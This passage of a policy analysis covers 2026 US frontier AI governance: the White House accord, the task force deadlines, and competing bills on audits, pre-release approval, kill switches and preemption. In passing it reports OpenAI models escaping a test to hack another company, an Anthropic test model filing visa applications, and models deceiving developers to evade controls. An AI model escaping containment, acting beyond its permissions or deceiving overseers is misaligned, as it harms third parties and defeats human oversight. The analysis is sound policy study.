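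By late July the White House had shared its unpublished draft framework with the leading AI companies, which were sending comments. It reportedly finished the framework in early August but still kept it private.

### Warner's letter

On August 4, Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats (Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff) wrote to Lutnick and five other senior officials. OpenAI models had broken out of a test and hacked another company in July, and the senators wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about such abilities. But they complained that officials were acting case by case under rules nobody else could see.

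The letter, published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026), gave officials 30 days to answer nine sets of questions. The senators asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using, who made the decisions, and how a company could see the evidence against it and appeal. They also asked whether officials had used the prospect of export controls to demand changes to a model, and how officials recorded such demands. This may be the most important question, because if a company quietly changes its model to avoid a penalty, outsiders have no visible order to challenge.

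The senators also used the argument about China against the administration, writing that customers may choose Chinese models if Washington can switch off American ones without warning. As evidence, they said a Chinese AI company's share price had roughly doubled after the June directive, and that the company hacked in July had needed a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help. The share price reflects investors' expectations and doesn't show whether customers switched. The refusals came from American companies' own safeguards, so they support the senators' case only if fear of the government had made those safeguards stricter.

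No Republican signed the letter. Still, the senators' main request, a public framework written into law, was close to what Anthropic had asked for in June.

### Trump's post and the September accord

PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by mid-September technology executives were themselves asking for regulation, while Trump and Congress were in no hurry. On September 14, Trump responded on Truth Social by asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also wrote, in the post Solender links to, that China's president, Xi Jinping, had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

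Trump's question has several possible answers. Executives may sincerely fear their products, or they may expect rules that their competitors would find harder to meet, as Sacks had alleged of Anthropic. They may also want every company to slow down together because none can risk doing so alone. The post does not strictly contradict the June directive, which was about foreign spies using a model to hack, not about a model acting on its own.

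Two weeks later Trump took a different tone. On September 29 he had lunch at the White House with a group that included Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Amazon's Jeff Bezos. That day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for AI.

The main text is one page long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

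- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump had called an AI takeover a hoax before he signed the accord, which asks companies to check whether their models are under control. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei called the accord only "a start", and its text leaves open whether these steps will later become law.

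The White House had secured similar agreements before. Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments in 2023, including those in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In March 2026 Trump obtained a pledge on data centers and electricity bills, described in the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). But by September the administration had also shown that it could punish a company that displeased it.

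### Johnson, Cruz and the Senate

Speaker Mike Johnson attended the lunch and afterward promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but did not commit to any legislation. He instead praised the industry's statement of principles, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

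Earlier that day Warner had asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill that would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Ted Cruz blocked it, saying the bill would give the board and the department too much authority and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". That objection applies even more strongly to the June directive, which Commerce imposed with no judge involved. Cruz also said that any federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws.

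Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, doubted that companies preparing record-breaking stock offerings would put safety before their share price. Among Republicans, Josh Hawley repeated the call for mandatory testing in an article published that day, and Thom Tillis suggested some form of industry certification.

### The task force and the December deadlines

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on October 4 Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. Kupor's old job doesn't show that he favors the firm, but it is a reason to watch his decisions.

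The task force's first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord's four layers do not include reporting incidents to the government, so officials were already asking for more than the companies had agreed to.

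The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has until about mid-February 2027 to advise on how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's council of advisers on science and technology, which Sacks was co-chairing in July, to assess the risks, including how to control models and hold someone accountable for them (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

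The accord had set no dates. On December 3, after meeting the task force, the six companies agreed to the following deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
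| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

The companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. They may hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The last commitment, to hold the board meeting, is the weakest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold it.

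### Private deals compared with a statute

Companies can also influence legislation through lobbying, campaign money and testimony, but other people can usually read a bill and object before Congress votes on it. The White House asked AI companies to comment on its draft framework while keeping it from the public, so critics could not propose changes to the text or check whose suggestions officials accepted. Officials have good reason to keep some test methods secret, because publishing them could help hackers, but that does not justify hiding who makes decisions or how a company can appeal.

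Private deals also make favoritism easier. Lau and colleagues report that in July the White House brokered an agreement that let Meta and Google send lower-level executives to a Senate hearing on child safety instead of their chief executives. In return, the administration backed a bill named after James Woods, a 17-year-old who died by suicide after blackmailers targeted him on Instagram. His parents condemned the deal, saying it suggested that "access and influence may carry more weight than the lives of children". The bill may do some good, but the companies used their access to spare their chief executives from public questioning.

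The evidence of favoritism among AI developers is weaker. Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request, and OpenAI's president is a major donor to a network that, like Trump, wants light regulation. But officials learned of the jailbreak when Anthropic's models were already in use, so they could no longer ask the company to delay the release.

The directive also shows that a president who makes deals can weaken a company as well as help it. Anthropic's lobbying did not protect it in June. Just Security argues that voluntary rules can increase the power of both the White House and industry. Companies gain a say over the rules but come to depend on the White House's goodwill, so they may hesitate to criticize the president.

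Speed is the best argument for acting without Congress. Commerce stopped access to two models within hours, and the accord's last deadline falls about four months after the signing. Congress has moved far more slowly. But Commerce also reversed itself after 18 days without publicly justifying either decision. A statute could keep most of the speed by allowing emergency orders, subject to quick review by a judge.

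A statute would also be easier to enforce. A company that misses a deadline under the accord breaks no law, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Commerce could threaten another directive, but punishment would then depend on officials' willingness to act, and personal access to officials helps a company most when they have that discretion.

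Private deals probably give AI companies as a group more influence over safety rules than an ordinary statute would, but they leave each company more exposed to the president. A bad statute could serve the companies better than the accord, because it would be hard to repeal and might override stricter state laws. The promise to hire auditors is only a modest gain for the public, because Illinois had already passed a law in July requiring outside audits of the largest developers. If Congress blocked state AI laws, as Trump wants, without requiring audits itself, companies could replace that legal duty with a promise.

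## The frontier AI bills of 2026

The White House accord created no legal duties for the companies that signed it. In 2026, several members of Congress wrote bills that would create some, and the December texts were much stricter than the first, which appeared in June. By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

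### The events that legislators cited

Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model in April. Charlie Bullock of LawAI writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities" led to a remarkable shift in the policy debate, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks of AI. Representative Lori Trahan said that Mythos had shown "in an instant" that AI comes with enormous risk (interview in Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

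In July, OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that week that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

AI company employees then issued public warnings in September. Senator Adam Schiff responded within days, asking in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". Schiff represents California, where many of the companies are based, and wrote that he had been hearing about the "existential threat to humankind for years". He can't have learned much from the September warnings, but they made his colleagues and voters more likely to listen.

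The dates limit how much each event can have shaped the bills. The June draft was lengthy and long expected, so its sponsors had probably begun it before they heard of Mythos. The July bill came out in the same week as the news about Hugging Face, so the incident could have influenced the press release at most. The clearest case of an event leading to proposed text came a month later, when Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the July bill, wanted to add language on containment, meaning ways to keep a model inside its test environment. He also pushed for a September markup, as Kelley reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

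### The June draft

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, with two more members from each party. Under the draft, AI companies would accept federal audits, and in exchange states could not regulate how the companies develop models for three years.

The main duties fell on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* describes what such a company would have to do:

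- publish a safety framework explaining how it judges and manages "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage
- hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by CAISI, to check twice a year whether the company was complying and whether its framework was adequate
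- report critical safety incidents within 15 days and imminent risks within 24 hours

A violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. That is 73 percent of revenue for the smallest company in this group but less than 1 percent for a company that takes in $50 billion, so the fine would worry the smaller frontier developers much more than the largest ones.

The draft's definitions were broader than those in state law in some respects and narrower in others. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The state laws require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The draft had no such limit, so a long series of smaller cyberattacks might count. But its definition of a critical safety incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.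 The draft also exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, so a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have been exempt from even the lighter duties.

CAISI would nominally have become permanent in law, with a budget of $100 million a year. Trahan called that a tenfold increase from $15 million, though it is less than sevenfold, and acknowledged that Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The center's powers would have ended after three years, at about the same time as preemption. Trahan said the expiry date on preemption would force Congress to revisit the law. If Congress did not agree on a renewal, states would have regained their authority at about the time that CAISI, which was to license the auditors, lost its powers.

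Trahan defended preemption by saying that a block on state laws without a meaningful federal standard "is a moratorium, and I won't sign onto that". She distinguished between developing a model and using it. The federal government would regulate how models are trained, while states could still regulate the use of AI in hiring, housing, health care and lending. This distinction is harder to apply to a companion chatbot that harms a child because of how its developer trained it than to a hiring tool. Trahan admitted that the distinction was difficult to draft and asked critics to show her where the wording failed.

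An explanatory document from her office named some of the state laws the draft would affect. The draft would override a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI content. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call points out that the draft's text did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

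### Who objected, and to what

The technology industry mostly liked the draft. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported it. NetChoice also favored it, but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. Industry groups therefore wanted to keep the preemption and weaken the protections the public would get in return.

Safety groups wanted the reverse. Brad Carson, who runs the Public First network and is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. The week of the release, his group began running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard "should protect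 at least as much as it preempts".

Unions joined the opposition, although a quarter of the draft was about work. Its workforce title would have required employers to say in layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, to estimate how many jobs it had eliminated, and to describe any retraining they had offered. The Labor Department would have tracked at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI. The AFL-CIO labor federation still objected to preemption. When Hendrix asked about this resistance, Trahan replied that labor "is not a monolith".

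The most damaging response came from her own party. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, among them Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Less than two years earlier, Lieu and Obernolte had led the House task force, which avoided the hardest choices, including preemption, which a bill had to address.

Bullock's assessment explains why people who agreed about the dangers disagreed about the draft. He thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that its preemption of state law was so broad that the draft as a whole was "net-negative as written".

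### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. They kept the draft's provisions on frontier developers and deferred those on the workforce. That made the bill shorter and easier to handle in committee, but it also removed the draft's benefits for workers.

The July version's preemption was narrower than that of the June draft, which covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model. According to BillTrack50's summary, the July version would override state laws that impose new substantive obligations on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, while states would keep their authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors. Accounts differ on whether it would also have overridden laws already in force. The Foundation for American Innovation writes that the federal framework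 would take precedence over "new state laws" on these subjects. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that it would also preempt SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. A research institute that favored the bill asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready, which suggests that it too expected existing laws to be preempted.

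Oversight became stronger in several ways. Companies would report incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, either during development or after release. This would have given the department a proper legal basis for the kind of intervention it improvised against Anthropic in June. Licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers continually instead of every six months. The sponsors now considered research and development spending as well as revenue when deciding which companies to cover. That narrows the gap for laboratories with large budgets and no sales, unless the final text requires a company to exceed both limits.

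Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". His praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, so it isn't a neutral sample. But several of the endorsements include complaints, and the supporters have different priorities. Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft, while Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised its "light-touch" approach. Some of the draft's critics came to support the bill after seven weeks of comments.

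The bill had not won a vote by September, when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Getting out of committee might not have been enough. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Outside groups meanwhile raised their demands. On September 16, a coalition organized around Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders about the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. Its members ranged from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for, at minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Of these, the July bill fully provided only the audits.

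### Anthropic's draft

In October, Politico obtained and published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been showing to lawmakers. Anthropic confirmed that the draft was genuine and said it represented proposals the company had been making to federal and state lawmakers since June.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches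 Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

That condition ruled out the crudest form of corruption but not the ordinary one, in which a company pays a strict evaluator in full and hires a more lenient one the following year. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves, without a license or federal standards. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

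Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal court order to block a model. The court would have given no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also have barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

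Hashim, a severe critic of the draft, still thinks it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the June directive, Anthropic also had a respectable reason to want a judge involved. But if it feared arbitrary orders, it could have asked for a quick appeal after an emergency order. Instead it asked for a full court case before one, which protects the company but leaves the model running during the case.

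After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The episode is unusually good evidence about industry influence because it shows what a company asked for in private. It is also evidence that this influence has limits, since none of the three main bills under discussion in December would preempt stronger state laws, and none includes Anthropic's proposed requirement that the government go to court first, as far as published comparisons show.

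### Three bills in December

Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act. In July she had praised "a single, clear national standard", but the new version left stronger state laws in force, in line with her call for floor preemption after the election. Obernolte's name was no longer on the bill, though Trahan said they were still talking. He had presented the July version as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, so the loss of preemption is the obvious explanation, though he may have had other reasons.

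Two competing proposals came out in the same week. Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 and the draft text on December 2. Schiff announced his MONITOR Act the next day. The table relies mainly on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. A dash means that the article's comparison mentions no such term.

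| Question | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
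| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Commerce secretary can block release; emergency orders to halt |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for release | Yes |
| Liability | — | — | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| State laws | Stronger laws stay in force | Stronger laws stay in force | Stronger laws stay in force |
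| Start dates | — | — | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Republican support | None formally; talks with Obernolte | None | Maloy |

The row on state laws shows the biggest change since June. The election probably did more to cause that change than the hacking incidents or the September warnings. The narrowing of preemption began in July, after criticism of the draft, and Trahan called for floor preemption only after Democrats had won the election. A party about to take over both chambers has less need to offer preemption in return for Republican votes. The incidents did make strict federal rules easier to defend.

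The SAFE AI Act meets all three of the coalition's demands. Trahan's bill lacks the government standards. It would require a company to show an outside verifier that its safety framework was adequate, but no federal rule would set how safe a model has to be. The lack of a federal rule has some advantages because tests in this field go out of date within months, but it also means that a verifier with low expectations could approve almost anything.

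The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that addresses the speed of AI development. CAISI could require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what it puts into developing new models, and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people directing the work. There is no agreed measure of how fast capabilities grow, so the agency would have to invent one and defend it against companies with far more data.

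The sponsors gave different reasons for supporting the same text. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for states. Maloy stressed clear rules, "an outside set of eyes" and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. A Republican who cares about state authority may find a bill without preemption easier to support than one with it. Maloy is only one example so far, and her colleagues in the leadership have argued the opposite.

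### How exposed each bill is to capture

The June draft required each large developer to "retain" its own verifier, which in practice makes the developer the verifier's customer. Companies also hire their own financial auditors, with mixed results. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then set up a board to inspect auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

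AI verifiers would depend on their clients even more. There are roughly five frontier laboratories, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so a verifier that worked for all of them would lose about a fifth of its customers if it offended one. The FRONTIER Act's main protection against this dependence is licensing. If CAISI can revoke a license for careless work, a verifier has reason to fear being too lenient as well as too harsh. This protection would work only if CAISI were willing to revoke licenses and had its own experts to recognize a careless audit.

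Schiff wrote in September that he wanted "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and that Congress should require every company to have them. His bill, like Trahan's, relies on private verifiers. In both bills, how the verifiers are chosen and paid matters more than whether they are called independent. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. If the clearinghouse also assigned an evaluator to each company, developers could pay into a common fund without choosing their own evaluators. Either sponsor could add this without changing the rest of the bill.

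The MONITOR Act carries a second risk because companies could not release a model without approval. A company with an approved model could keep selling it while a rival waited, so it would gain from any delay it could cause. Officials could also treat approval as a favor each time a developer finished a model. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. A written procedure would at least let a company see the rules and challenge a refusal, which Anthropic could hardly do in June.

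Government testers, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not be paid by the companies they test. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that with so few laboratories, a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. But evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, or hope for a job there at several times their salary. Bank regulators have faced the same problem and rotate the examiners who lead teams at large banks. The June draft would have let CAISI pay technical experts more than usual, which would help a little.

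The other weakness is staffing. Discussing a similar requirement, the institute warns that testing before release is effective only if CAISI can keep up with every new model. If it can't, releases must wait or the tests must become shallower, and companies would probably lobby for shallower tests. They would have even more to gain from influencing the pacing power. A limit on growth could protect the public from a dangerous race, but it could also protect whichever company was ahead when the limit took effect.

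### The kill switch and the ban

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

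The bill is easier to explain to voters than any of the others. A shutdown switch works well for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, but it does nothing about a stolen or downloaded copy, and officials would order a shutdown only after they noticed a problem. Regulatory capture is a smaller danger under this bill because it involves no private auditors and gives officials little to bargain over in normal times. The company would still build the switch, so somebody else ought to test it.

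Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules. The ban leaves companies little to negotiate except what counts as superintelligent. The pause is more open to lobbying, because every frontier developer would want it to end and could achieve that by persuading one regulator to write rules they could accept. The bill would thus concentrate the industry's lobbying on that regulator's decision.

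The ban applies before anyone builds the system, Hawley and Blumenthal's earlier testing bill applies before a company releases a model, and the kill switch applies after something has gone wrong. Congress could pass the testing bill and the kill switch together.

### Prospects for 2027

Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says its drafters are seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees.

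Democrats will then choose the committee chairs, which removes one obstacle. The FRONTIER Act waited for months in a House committee with a Republican chair. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is next in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee.

The seven seats Democrats gained should give them 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 they would normally still need to end a filibuster. Some Republicans will want preemption in return for their votes, since Cruz has said that any federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws. The trade that Trahan offered in June and withdrew by December could therefore come back, perhaps in July's narrower version.

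Trump can also veto any bill that passes. Overriding a veto would take the votes of at least 13 Republican senators and probably around 30 House Republicans. He has several reasons to veto a bill. He wants one federal standard that replaces state laws, he called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and a statute would limit the discretion his officials now have. But his administration already asks companies to hold models back and hire auditors, so a bill that wrote this into law would be awkward for him to denounce. Attaching it to the annual defense bill would make it harder to veto, but would also let a few negotiators settle the text.

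The timing also poses a problem for Democrats. If the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in January 2029, when the next president takes office. But the emergency powers would start almost immediately, and Trump's commerce secretary would hold them. By voting for the bill, members who objected to the June directive against Anthropic would give the same department firmer authority to issue another.

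Voters may push both parties toward a deal. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Moran argued in Transformer that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer these worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Trahan wrote for the same series that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver.

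Members have also begun to organize across party lines. In September, Subramanyam and Russell Fry founded a caucus for small AI businesses, Solender reported. As an informal group, the caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but it can supply votes, and its members are likely to ask for high thresholds that spare small firms. The FRONTIER Act already had such thresholds in July, as well as three Republican sponsors and support from groups with different priorities. If Congress passes a frontier AI law before 2029, it will more likely resemble that bill than either of its stricter successors.
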